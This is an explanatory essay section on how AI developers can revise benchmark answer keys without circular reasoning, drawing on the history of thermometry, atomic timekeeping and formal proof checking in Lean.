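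Developers often trust a model because it agrees with an answer key, and then use the model to correct that key. This looks circular, because if the key was unreliable, so was their reason for trusting the model.

The history of the thermometer suggests that the circle can be harmless. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls the process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the one before and may help correct it. People began with sensations of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids expanded roughly as they felt hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show changes in temperature but have no numbered scale. Thermoscope readings then contradicted some of the sensations. Isaac notes, for example, that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel colder. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, Chang compares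 the process to looking through scratched glasses, which still let the wearer see the scratches.

The notes also describe how iteration could have solved a problem in one of Daniel Fahrenheit's experiments. Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of two fluids after mixing them, but the temperature of the mixing vessel affected the result. The vessel therefore had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that temperature and repeating.

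Suppose that the fluids alone would settle at 60 degrees, and that they need ten times as much heat as the vessel to warm by one degree. If the vessel starts at *T*, the mixture settles at

(10 × 60 + *T*)/11.

Starting from 50 degrees, successive results are about 59.1, 59.9 and 60.0. The error shrinks elevenfold each time because fresh fluid enters in every round and outweighs the vessel. Repeated revisions can improve an answer key in the same way if each one brings in new evidence, but not if a model only repeats what it learned from the key.

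The philosopher Eran Tal has studied a more troublesome circularity in Coordinated Universal Time, the world's official time scale. According to Isaac's account of this work, metrologists calculate the time scale as a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and they give more weight to clocks that have matched earlier values of that average.

Giving more weight to clocks that agree with the average could go wrong if clocks shared a fault. Suppose two clocks gain 3 nanoseconds a day and a third keeps perfect time. With equal weights, the average gains 2 nanoseconds a day. The faulty clocks differ from it by 1 nanosecond and the perfect clock by 2, so the perfect clock loses weight and the average gets worse. Metrologists guard against this by calibrating the ordinary atomic clocks against caesium clocks that realize the definition of the second. Developers run the same risk when they give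 more weight to AI judges that agree with the rest of a panel, so they need some questions whose answers they have established without the panel.

Independent methods also helped with temperature. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water and compared a mercury thermometer's readings with calculated temperatures. The NYU notes report that the thermometer read 38.6 when the calculated temperature was 40, on a scale from 0 for melting ice to 80 for boiling water. De Luc's calculation also relied on assumptions, so the comparison could not settle which figure was right. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current, and found that mercury froze at −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers, which worked on a different principle, gave readings within half a degree of that.

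Chang and Isaac disagree about what such progress achieves. Chang argues that scientists have no access to temperature apart from their measurements, so they can judge progress by qualities such as consistency and precision, but not by closeness to the truth. Isaac replies that when methods with different assumptions converge on a precise value, they reveal something about the world. Answer keys need Isaac's stricter test, because a key and the models that revise it could become consistent by sharing the same mistakes. A correction is safest when people can check it without trusting the model that proposed it, as with the question about the four stars, where no angles could produce the key's answer.

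Iteration also works only if people can make the concept more precise. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) extends Chang's account to tests of people's sense of smell. But *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardized. Revising a key for "helpfulness" may therefore produce a series of different tests instead of approaching one right answer.

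### Formal proof as a reference

Mathematics comes closest to giving AI developers a reference as exact as a unit definition. Someone writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, a model supplies a proof, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. If the checker works correctly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the stated assumptions. The check requires no answer key or second model, and its result doesn't depend on the data the first model was trained on.

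A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what its writer meant. Suppose a benchmark maker wants a proof that if *n* is a positive whole number and *n*² = 16, then *n* = 4, but types 15 instead of 16. No whole number has a square of 15, so the assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from them. The checker would accept a valid proof that *n* = 4, or one that *n* = 7. A model could earn full marks without solving the intended problem.

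A mistranslation can also make a true statement impossible to prove. In ordinary arithmetic, (*a* − *b*) + *b* always equals *a*. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and (3 − 5) + 5 is 5 rather than 3. The statement is therefore false when written in Lean using natural numbers, and a model's failure to prove it is not a mistake.

Ordinary code can fail in the same way, as it did in RuleArena Tax's answer key and SWE-bench Verified's "get_annotation" test. In both cases, the code ran exactly as written but didn't match the task.

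Benchmark makers can catch some of these faults by testing a formal statement on small numbers and by asking a model to prove a contradiction from the statement's assumptions. They can also have two people translate the same problem separately and then prove that the two versions are equivalent, but both people could still have misread the original problem in the same way.
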